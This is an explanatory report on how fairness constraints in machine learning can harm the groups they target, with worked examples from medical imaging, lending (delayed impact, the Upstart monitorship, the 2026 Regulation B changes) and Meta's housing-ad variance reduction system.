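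The penalties also had erratic effects on fairness measures. One penalty equalised scores across age groups among patients who were readmitted. It also reduced the difference in scores between age groups among all patients from 0.041 to 0.001 (zero means identical distributions), but the AUC fell substantially in every age group. Applying the same kind of penalty to sex increased the difference it was supposed to remove, from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the strongest setting.

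### Newer evidence

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of bias correction in medicine, 30 of which reported success. This seems to contradict the results above, but the review relied on each study's own definition of success. The studies shared no definition or threshold, none had tested a corrected model in real clinical use, and all of them measured fairness between groups. A study that narrowed a gap by making every group worse off could therefore count as a success. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that researchers published their failures less often. The review included only studies published by November 2022.

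Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, set a stricter test called NH-Fair. They carefully tuned an ordinary model with no fairness correction, then checked whether each method served both groups at least as well as that model did. They used seven image datasets, two of them on skin disease. Their test results for 13 methods cover 90 combinations of method and dataset.

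| Result compared with ordinary training | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups gained | 29 |
| The worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost | 9 |
| Both groups lost | 39 |
| The better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost | 13 |

The test was lenient in one way, because the researchers tuned every method and preferred the versions that did no harm. But many of the differences were smaller than one percentage point, so some of the 39 joint losses may be noise. Seven of the 29 joint gains came from RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images and has no fairness requirement.

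The results for HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, depend heavily on the method. The task is to recognise malignant lesions, and the groups are younger and older patients. AUC here runs from 0 to 100, and an equalised-odds score of 100 means that error rates are the same in both groups.

| Training method | AUC, all patients | AUC, worse-off group | AUC gap | Equalised-odds score |
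|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 84.7 | 4.1 | 86.8 |
| GapReg (penalty) | 85.0 | 82.6 | 3.1 | 98.2 |
| MCDP (penalty) | 83.0 | 80.3 | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Bias Mimicking (resampling) | 89.5 | 86.5 | 3.0 | 85.7 |
| RandAugment (distorted images) | 89.1 | 84.7 | 5.0 | 88.4 |

The two penalties nearly equalised the error rates and narrowed the AUC gap, but the worse-off group's AUC fell by two to four points. Bias Mimicking, which changes how often each kind of example appears in training, raised that group's AUC and narrowed the gap as much as the penalties did. RandAugment helped only the better-off group on this dataset, which widened the gap.

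Penalties do not always make groups worse off. On Fitz17k, a collection of skin-disease images grouped by light and dark skin, the MCDP penalty raised the worse-off group's AUC from 88.4 to 90.5. Tan and colleagues also tested large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Larger versions were more accurate on average but did not reliably have smaller gaps between groups.

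### What the best possible classifier would do

Experiments alone cannot show whether the fairness constraint or the training method caused the harm. Yang and colleagues separate the two by studying the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true risk for every set of features to make decisions with the lowest possible expected loss, so any harm it does under a constraint comes from the constraint.

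Without a constraint, this classifier selects everyone whose risk η (eta) is above a threshold c. With a constraint, it selects a person when

η > c + λ* · ν

Here ν (nu) measures how much selecting this person widens the gap, and it is negative if selecting them narrows the gap. λ* is the penalty on the gap, set just high enough to keep the gap within the allowed limit. For demographic parity in an attribute-aware system, ν is 1 divided by the group's share of the population, positive for the better-off group and negative for the other. The threshold therefore rises for everyone in the better-off group and falls for everyone in the other, as it did for the invented lender.

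The better-off group can then only lose selections, starting with the people closest to the threshold, and the disadvantaged group can only gain them. Yang and colleagues prove this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. A stricter limit on the gap never weakens either effect. They also prove that the share of selected people who have the outcome cannot fall in the better-off group or rise in the disadvantaged group, so a larger share of the disadvantaged group's selections may be mistakes.

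The guarantee that the disadvantaged group is never harmed applies only to the rate the metric equalises. That is reassuring when being selected is a benefit in itself, but a scan or a treatment mainly helps people who need it. The original threshold c already minimised each group's expected harm from missed illness and needless procedures, as weighted by the hospital. Moving it in either direction therefore leaves both groups worse off on average by that weighting. The disadvantaged group is better off only if the hospital had given too little weight to that group's missed illnesses.

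### Masked patients

In an attribute-blind system, ν depends on a person's features. It is positive for features that are more common in the better-off group and negative for features that are more common in the worse-off group. Yang and colleagues use the term "masked candidates" for people whose features are more typical of the other group. These people can lose from a correction meant to help their own group, as a small invented example shows.

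A hospital uses a learned system to decide who gets a follow-up scan. It treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a needless scan, so it scans anyone with more than a 20% chance of disease. There are 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and the system's only input is which of three patterns a patient's test results follow.

| Test results | Patients in A | Patients in B | Chance of disease |
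|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Pattern 2 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Pattern 3 | 500 | 700 | 5% |

The hospital scans patients with patterns 1 and 2, who make up 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Now it has to meet demographic parity without using group membership. Pattern 2 does not affect the gap, because it is equally common in both groups. Scanning pattern 1 adds 20 points to the gap and scanning pattern 3 would remove 20, so the hospital has to treat patterns 1 and 3 alike.

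Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 0.8 and a needless scan as a loss of 0.2. Refusing to scan a patient with pattern 1 then raises the expected loss by 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.05, or 20 for all 400 of them. Scanning a patient with pattern 3 raises it by 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15, or 180 for all 1,200. Refusing scans to patients with pattern 1 is therefore the way to comply that adds the least loss. Both groups' scan rates fall to 20%, and nobody gains a scan.

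The 100 patients in B with pattern 1, about 25 of whom have the disease, are masked candidates who lose their scans because their test results resemble those of patients in A. The share of scans that find disease rises from 35% in A and 42% in B to 50% in both. An audit that measured only parity and this share would show an improvement.

If the hospital could use group membership, it would refuse scans to only 200 of the patients in A with pattern 1, at a loss of 10, and B would keep all its scans. The blind system can also raise the scan rate in both groups. If patients with pattern 3 had a 19% chance of disease, scanning all 1,200 would mean a loss of only 12, so the hospital would scan everyone.

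Yang and colleagues give general conditions for both results. In effect, they compare the loss from each change of decision per point by which it narrows the gap. In the example, this loss is 1 per point for refusing pattern 1 and 9 for accepting pattern 3. Neither group's rate can rise if the original rule selected nobody with features typical of the worse-off group and every possible refusal has a smaller loss per point than every possible acceptance. Neither group's rate can fall if the original rule selected everyone with features typical of the better-off group and acceptances have the smaller loss per point.

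Most real data will not meet either of these strict conditions. The best policy then usually mixes refusals and acceptances, and the result for each group depends on how common each set of features is. Tightening the limit can even turn a group's loss into a gain.

Medical images do not fit neatly into either category. The input may contain no label for race, but Ferrante and Echeveste cite research showing that networks can identify race from X-rays. A network that does this well could act much like an attribute-aware system.

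### Why trained networks can do worse than the optimum

The theory does not explain all the harm in the experiments. Pfohl and colleagues gave their models each patient's race, sex and age, so the models were attribute-aware. Such a model can meet demographic parity without lowering any group's AUC. It can rank patients within each group and treat equal ranks alike, for example by scanning the top tenth of each group. This preserves the order within each group, and therefore the AUC, though the scores are no longer calibrated. When a penalty for demographic parity lowers the AUC in every group, the training method has added harm that parity did not require.

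Equalised odds at every threshold is more demanding. If a model ranks one group's patients more accurately than another's, the only way to equalise the two without better information is to make the first group's scores less accurate. This is levelling down even when done perfectly. But the group with the less accurate scores does not have to be made worse off, whereas in the X-ray experiments every group was.

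One likely reason is that a network can satisfy all three penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested by giving every patient the same score, which leaves no difference between groups. As λ grows, making the scores less informative becomes an easy way to lower the total loss. Because one network scores all the groups, this can make predictions worse for every group.

Large networks can also memorise their training images. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a study by Zietlow and colleagues of published methods for reducing error gaps in computer vision. None of these methods had measured error rates on images kept out of training. If a network labels every training image correctly, it has no error gap on those images for a method to correct. The smaller gaps on new images probably came from a general decline in performance. Zietlow and colleagues found that most of the methods lowered average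 recall, the share of true cases a model finds, for every group.

Real training data are limited too, whereas the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the exact risks. Developers may also tune one model better than another. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, its learning rate and the network's starting weights affected both accuracy and the gap between groups. A fairness method can look harmless if it is compared with a badly tuned ordinary model.

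### Whether equality can justify the harm

Better training would remove some levelling down. The rest raises a moral question, which Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss using a hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer. The model misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. To use invented numbers, suppose it catches 70% of cases among black patients and 90% among white patients.

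The developers can flag more black patients whose results are uncertain. This leads to more needless check-ups but catches, say, 80% of cancers in black patients. If going further would cause too many needless check-ups, the developers can close the remaining 10-point gap only by lowering the figure for white patients to 80%. Out of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the model would then miss 100 more, and no black patient would be better off.

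Mittelstadt and colleagues accept making one group worse off if this is necessary to help another or serves another defensible goal. They argue that developers rarely have such a justification. Usually nobody decides that those particular patients should be worse off, or asks what their loss achieves.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous. If equality is good in itself, a town that abolishes public housing because it was unequally distributed has made things better in one way, even though no tenant gains. Many people find this hard to believe because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Christiano and Braynen, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, give the more extreme example of a lifeboat that will sink with three passengers but not with two. Someone who cared only about equality would have to prefer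 that all three drown.

Egalitarians usually reply that almost nobody cares only about equality. A pluralist, who values both equality and welfare, can say that levelling down makes things better in one respect but worse overall. An egalitarian can also deny that an outcome has to be better for someone to be better. Christiano and Braynen reply that a sound principle of equality ranks an equal state in which everyone does well above an equal state in which everyone does badly.

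None of these replies gives a hospital much reason to make the cancer model worse. Even if equal detection rates have some value in themselves, a pluralist would have to weigh that value against 100 missed cancers. An optimiser that balances accuracy against a gap between groups makes a similar trade-off, but accuracy is a poor measure of welfare because it counts a missed cancer and a needless check-up as equal mistakes.

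Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, defend equal error rates by arguing that nobody obviously deserves a higher chance of a wrong prediction. But a gap in error rates can exist without anyone deserving it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older patients' X-rays may be harder to read because these patients often have several illnesses. That could justify giving them extra tests, but making predictions less accurate for younger patients would not help the older ones.

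Egalitarians have a stronger case when a person's relative position matters. If a clinic has 100 places, a higher score for one patient can keep another from getting one. Lowering an unjustified advantage then helps somebody, so it is redistribution and not levelling down in the strict sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American college sports, where men's teams in prestigious programmes receive much more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so equal funding would require cutting some of the men's.

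Accurate diagnosis is not normally scarce in this way, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't prevent a doctor from finding another's. Follow-up scans may be scarce, though, and a hospital could then defend flagging fewer white patients if it gave the freed scans to black patients who needed them more. Someone has to arrange that transfer, because a classifier usually has no information about how many scans are available.

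Some egalitarians value equality because inequality damages relations between people, making some arrogant and others servile. But levelling down can damage those relations too. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. Black residents gained no pools, and the city showed contempt for them by closing the pools rather than sharing them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971, so a measure can be legal without being fair.

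A temporary loss can sometimes force an improvement. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences while the validity of the state's marriage law was in dispute, as a protest in support of same-sex couples. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly hold back or weaken a model that works well only for the advantaged group, until it works acceptably for everyone. Unlike a permanent parity constraint, this would be a deliberate, temporary step towards a better model. Patients who could have benefited from the original model would still lose some or all of that benefit in the meantime.

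### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

The dispute would matter less if developers could improve fairness with little or no loss of accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues, who studied public-policy problems, argue that the loss is often negligible in practice. Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that biased labels can make a trade-off appear where none exists.

Rodolfa's side is right when a small change to the threshold closes the gap, because reversing decisions close to the threshold does little harm. If patients' risks are spread evenly around the threshold, moving it twice as far changes twice as many decisions, and each change does twice as much harm on average, so the total harm is four times as large. A modest correction can therefore do almost no harm even when exact parity would do a lot.

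Making a model fairer can also improve its overall performance if the original model was not as good as it could have been. On skin images, for example, better training with RandAugment and Bias Mimicking helped at least one group without harming the other. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no room for improvement, so any constraint that changes its decisions worsens its performance.

A small average loss can still be a large loss for some patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its accuracy falls by 10 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point.

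The argument about labels depends on what kind of errors the records contain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors diagnosed only 100 of them. A model that flags exactly those 100 is 100% accurate according to the records, but its true accuracy is 90%. If a fairness constraint led the model to flag all 200, its measured accuracy would fall to 90% even though its true accuracy rose to 100%.

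But this can happen only if the labels are less accurate for one group than for another and the constraint pushes decisions in the direction that corrects the error. Zhang and colleagues checked their X-ray labels, which a computer program had produced from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Label quality was worst for patients over 80, which may explain part of the gap between age groups.

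The check found no significant differences between ethnic groups, so biased labels probably do not explain the harm done by equalising error rates between those groups. Random errors that affect every group equally make a model look worse than it is, but they do not turn a real improvement into a measured decline. However, the check covered only about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, too few to rule out differences of several percentage points. The radiologist also read only the reports, not the images, so the check could not detect illnesses that the original doctors had missed.

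Other medical outcomes vary in how open they are to the same doubt. A death in hospital is hard to record wrongly, so label bias is a weak explanation when a model gets worse at predicting it. Health spending is a poor measure of illness when some patients have less access to care. Three of the studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed dealt with bias by changing the outcome that the model predicted. Correcting a wrong label addresses the cause directly, whereas a parity constraint helps only if it happens to change the predictions for the right patients.

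## Lending: a constraint that can lower the credit scores of the group it protects

In lending, a fairness constraint can later harm the people who seemed to benefit from it. A borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score, which makes the next loan more expensive or harder to get. If the constraint leads a lender to accept many people who can't repay, the group it should protect may end up with worse credit than before. Researchers call later effects of this kind delayed impact. An audit of selection rates and error rates will miss them, because those rates don't measure changes in borrowers' credit.

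### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied the problem with a model of a single round of loans. A person's score determines their chance p of repaying. A repaid loan raises the score by a fixed number of points, and a default lowers it, usually by more. Someone who gets no loan keeps the same score on average. To find the change in a group's mean score, multiply three numbers for each score and add up the results:

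share of the group with that score × their chance of a loan × average change per loan

The group improves if the total is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Liu and colleagues also describe relative harm, where a group ends up worse off than under the lender's most profitable policy, even if its mean score rises.

Suppose a Group B borrower at the invented lender gains 50 points for repaying a loan and loses 70 for defaulting. If p is the probability of repayment, the average change per loan is 50p − 70(1 − p) = 120p − 70. That is +26 in the top band, +2 in the middle band and −46 in the lowest.

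| Share of B that gets loans | Lowest-scoring borrowers | Change in B's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All of the top band | +5.2 |
| 50% | All of the middle band | +5.8 |
| 62.6% | A quarter of the lowest band | 0 |
| 70% | 200 people in the lowest band | −3.4 |
| 100% | All of the lowest band | −17.2 |

A graph of these results is called the outcome curve. It rises and then falls because the lender starts with the best applicants, so each additional borrower is no more likely to repay than the one before.

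Without a constraint, the lender accepts 50% of B, which happens to be the rate that raises B's average credit score the most. Suppose it then meets demographic parity by accepting 200 more people from B's lowest band. About 40 of them repay and gain a total of 2,000 points, while 160 default and lose 11,200. The net loss is 9,200 points, or 9.2 for each member of B, so B's average score falls by 3.4 points instead of rising by 5.8.

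### When the constraints help and when they harm

If A and B are the same size, the cheapest way to comply is still to refuse people in A, which doesn't change B's scores. But refusing them costs 40 per 1,000 applicants in A, while lending to B's lowest band costs 120 per 1,000 applicants in B, so lending to B is cheaper once A is more than three times as large as B. For equal opportunity, the costs are about 22 and 159, so the lender switches to lending to B's lowest band when A is about seven times as large.

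| Size of A compared with B | Change in B's mean score under parity | Change under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 times | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Between 3 and 7 times | −3.4 | +5.8 |
| More than 7 times | −3.4 | −6.4 |

A small protected group is therefore more likely to receive loans that its members can't repay. Liu and colleagues prove this in general. Demographic parity lowers B's mean score if B is a small enough share of the population and lending to B at A's usual rate would lower that score. The same is true of equal opportunity, except that the relevant lending rate is the one that would give B the same true positive rate as A.

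Neither parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for B. Suppose the two groups' scores have the same spread and differ only in their average, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in B with an above-average score would raise B's mean score. Equal opportunity then raises B's mean score whenever parity does, and sometimes when parity lowers it. But equal opportunity can also reduce lending to B. This happens if the lender selects B less often than A but already accepts a larger share of the people who would repay in B than in A.

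Both constraints can help B when the lender is more cautious than is good for B. Suppose a default costs the lender 2 instead of 1. The lender then needs a 67% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends only to the top band, which is 40% of A and 20% of B. It can reach parity most cheaply by accepting 200 people from B's middle band, which raises B's average gain from 5.2 to 5.6 points.

Liu and colleagues treat lenders as normally cautious, since a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when one repays. They assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's score on average. Under that assumption, a lender without a fairness constraint never lowers B's average score, although it may lend less than would be best for B.

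### A simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested whether decline could occur with realistic data by using the same American credit scores from 2003 as Hardt and colleagues, which ran from 300 to 850. They compared black borrowers, whom they counted as 18% of the population, with white non-Hispanic borrowers, the other 82%. A default meant being at least 90 days late on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues assumed that a default lowered a score by 150 points and repayment raised it by 75, so borrowers' scores rose on average if their chance of repaying was above 67%.

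The result depended on how much the bank lost on a default. When the loss was four times the profit on a repaid loan, an unconstrained bank would lend to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Demographic parity made the bank lend so much more to black borrowers that their mean score fell. Equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy changed their mean score by about the same amount, and neither lowered it.

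When the loss from a default was ten times the profit from a repaid loan, the unconstrained bank lent only to people with at least about a 91% chance of repaying. No policy then lowered the protected group's credit scores. A bank this strict turns away many people who would gain from a loan, so a parity constraint can add many borrowers before it reaches people who are likely to be harmed by one.

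Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but simulated the bank and the changes in score. If they had assumed a smaller penalty for default, parity could have extended lending further without lowering the mean. Likewise, using their figures of 75 and 150 points in the lending example would change B's result under parity from −3.4 to −19.5. The simulation shows that decline is possible under plausible assumptions, not that it has happened to real borrowers.

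### Errors in the scores and later rounds

The case for a constraint is stronger if the scores understate how reliable a group is, because more of the additional loans will then go to people who can repay. Liu and colleagues prove that a lender who underestimates B's scores will lend too little to B, whether or not it has to meet demographic parity. The same is true under equal opportunity if the errors meet an extra condition.

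In the lending example, the error would have to be large for parity to help B. The 200 extra loans would raise B's mean score only if people in the lowest band actually repaid more than 58% of the time, instead of the recorded 20%. If they repaid between 34% and 58% of the time, B's mean would still rise over the round, but by less than without the constraint.

Some people gain even when the mean score falls. Because of the constraint, the 40 people in B's lowest band who repay get a loan and a better score. The model leaves out the value of whatever they bought with the money, and the small drop in score that can follow a refused application. Someone who puts enough weight on these gains could accept some decline in the mean, though the 160 people who defaulted would have reason to object.

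Repeated lending can reverse a one-round result. Suppose 20% of the people in B's lowest band always repay, 80% never do, and a lender can tell them apart only by lending to them. The 200 extra loans lower B's mean by 9.2 points in the first round but reveal 40 reliable borrowers. If the lender then lends only to those 40, B's mean rises by 2 points in each later round, which makes up the loss after five such rounds. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hu and Chen in which parity also helps in the long run, since requiring it in a temporary labour market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one.

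A gain in the first round can also become a loss. About 80 of the cautious lender's 200 extra borrowers in B's middle band default. Suppose a default moves a person into the lowest band, repayment moves nobody up, and the top band stays the same. After two rounds, the middle band has shrunk from 300 people to 140. To keep selecting 40% of B, the lender must then accept 60 people from the lowest band. B's average gain in this third round is 2.7 points, compared with 5.2 without the constraint.

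Both examples depend on what a loan reveals about a borrower and on how easily people recover from a default. Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round partly because they thought general economic conditions might matter more than lending policy over longer periods.

### Constraining the later effect directly

A lender that knows how loans affect scores doesn't need parity as an indirect way to help B. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could raise B's mean score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. However, few lenders have a reliable formula for the later effects of their decisions. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm called ELF that uses past records instead. It needs:

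- each past applicant's features, group and actual outcome, such as repayment
- the old system's decision and the probability with which it made that decision
- a later measure of the applicant's well-being, such as their savings rate two years afterwards
- the lowest acceptable average of that measure for the protected group
- the highest acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks this limit, such as 5%

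The limit could be the group's average under the old system, so that a new model may not leave the group worse off. ELF then works in four steps:

1. It divides the records into two sets.
2. It trains a candidate model on one set, taking the limit into account.
3. It uses the other set to estimate how the group would fare under the candidate. Suppose the old system approved half the applicants with certain features and the candidate would approve 80%. ELF multiplies the later savings rates of the approved applicants by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those of the refused applicants by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
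4. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the group's average. If this is above the limit, ELF returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues prove that the chance of ELF returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than the user allowed. They also prove that, with enough data, ELF will almost certainly find an acceptable model if one exists.

The guarantee depends on conditions that lenders may not meet. ELF can't evaluate a decision that the old system never made. The hypothetical lender has never lent to anyone in B's lowest band, so its records contain no evidence about the 200 extra loans. The lender would have to make some of those loans at random before ELF could evaluate them.

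ELF also assumes that a decision affects similar people in the same way whichever model made it, and that the world has not changed since the lender collected the data. The second assumption is hard to meet for a measure that takes two years to observe, because a recession or a change in interest rates could make the records misleading. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the group's average, so some members may still be worse off.

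### How much accuracy Upstart would give up

A lender may reject a fairer model because it is less accurate, whatever its later effects. There is an unusually detailed public record of such a decision at Upstart, an American company whose software approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that Upstart's use of applicants' education could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) contains the main tests, and the firm's final report of the same title (2024) describes how the parties' discussions ended.

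The monitor found that Upstart's approval rate for black applicants was less than 90% of its rate for white applicants. That gap alone would not show that Upstart had broken the law. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The practice may still be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

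The monitor looked for such an alternative by removing different combinations of variables from Upstart's model, changing its training settings and measuring the results. It used estimates of applicants' race to compare the models, but the models did not use race to make decisions. The lender in Liu and colleagues' paper, by contrast, sets a separate threshold for each group.

To limit side effects, the monitor also would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group or became much less accurate for a particular group. It did not complete the accuracy check because Upstart replaced its model during the analysis. The table compares two of the alternatives with the model Upstart was using at the time.

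| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in the number of applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval rate for black applicants | Closer to the white rate | At least 90% of the white rate |

The error measure combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment. Its exact definition is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss of 4.8 points is relative to the total error. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model was correct, which the monitor knew was untrue.

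The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It calculated that the average error of Upstart's own model would typically vary by about 10 points in either direction from one test set to another. Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty, so the monitor thought a court would probably accept an alternative within the same range, which excluded Model 4.

Upstart objected that the right test is to compare the two models on the same data. If its model had errors of 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of loans, and an alternative had errors of 95, 105 and 115, each model's error would vary by 20 points, but the alternative would be 5 points worse on every set.

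Upstart's method is the better way to test whether an alternative is less accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the loss was large enough to matter. Upstart's own practice suggests that 4.8 points did matter, since it typically required an average improvement of only one point before replacing a model. Another test supports the monitor, because an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as its training data was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the monitor had chosen which variables to remove using data that included those later loans, so the test was not fully independent.

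Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if it has to be exactly as accurate as the existing model, because developers have usually optimised the existing model for the measure used to compare the two. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. Upstart offered its own method for finding alternatives and said the method could substantially reduce approval gaps, but the monitor did not validate that claim.

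The monitor also considered whether the extra loans might harm borrowers who went on to default. It was reassured that Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed more defaulters, although it also wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. These results are only indirect evidence of delayed impact, because two models can predict default equally well while one approves more people who will default. The data also covered only people Upstart had already lent to, and the tests did not measure anyone's later credit score.

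### American credit rules in 2026

The parties disagreed about what a court would require of Upstart, and the federal rules have since changed. Disparate-impact claims over credit relied on an "effects test" in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing the test. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule also states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It forbids lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, a scheme for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Upstart had proposed a programme of this general kind, using applicants' neighbourhoods to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups.

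The rule took effect on 21 July. It drew about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center predicts that the rule will practically eliminate special programmes run by for-profit lenders.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged the rule in federal court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had also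 been a party to the Upstart agreement. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second suit against the rule.

The federal change leaves some disparate-impact requirements in place. The federal rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and states can set their own requirements. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The monitor's search for alternative models might answer this objection, because it kept race out of decisions about individual applicants. But it used race to choose between models, and the association could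 object to that too.

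## Housing advertisements: a legal target met at the cost of reach

Upstart could decline the fairer model that its monitor preferred. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had less freedom over housing advertisements because it had promised to meet a numerical fairness target when it settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice in 2022. Meta built a system that met the target, but in outside tests, ads under this system reached about 10% fewer people on the same budget. The target does not cover how many people an ad reaches or the cost of reaching them.

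### How an ad ends up with a skewed audience

An advertiser on Meta sets a budget and chooses a target audience, such as adults in one city. Meta's software then decides which of those people see the ad. Whenever someone is about to see an ad, all the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the value of an ad in this auction as

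bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a learned prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also chooses the bid for each person, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an ad for flats has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01, and the best competing ad is worth 0.06. Meta's software predicts that Anna has a 3% chance of clicking and Ben a 2% chance. The ad is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for Anna, who sees it, and 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 for Ben, who doesn't. If the software predicts slightly more clicks from women in general, such small differences can give the ad a mostly female audience, even though the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

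Researchers have found such skews by sex and race in real campaigns with neutral targeting. In one test, Imana and colleagues ran an ad for a hair product stereotypically associated with black women. Black users made up about 43% of the people Meta could show the ad to, but received 60–65% of its impressions (individual displays of the ad to a person).

### What the settlement measured

The dispute began in 2018 with a complaint at the federal housing department. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the suit as the Justice Department's first against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to develop a "Variance Reduction System".

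The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. If an audience has 500 men and 500 women, and each woman saw twice as many ads as each man, the baseline is one-third men and two-thirds women.

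Variance, which has a different meaning here from the one in statistics, is the distance between this baseline and the ad's actual impressions:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of baseline − share of impressions|

If the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, and men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. That is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The calculation uses two categories for sex and four for race and ethnicity (white, Hispanic, African American and other).

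According to Meta's own paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), this measure resembles equal opportunity if an advertiser's targeting determines who qualifies for the ad, and demographic parity if the targeting is only a rough guess at who might be interested.

The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023. Each target sets the share of housing ads whose variance must be at or below 10% or 5%. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and Meta's later results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The targets for ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower.

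| | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | From December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

### How the system changes bids

The Variance Reduction System leaves the prediction of clicks alone and multiplies the bid. In the example, multiplying the bid for Ben by 1.5 raises the ad's value from 0.05 to 0.07, so Ben now sees it. Halving the bid for Anna lowers its value from 0.07 to 0.04, so Anna doesn't. Timmaraju and colleagues describe the steps:

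1. While an ad runs, the system counts its impressions by sex and estimated race. It does this in batches and adds random noise to protect privacy. The counts show which groups have received too few impressions so far.
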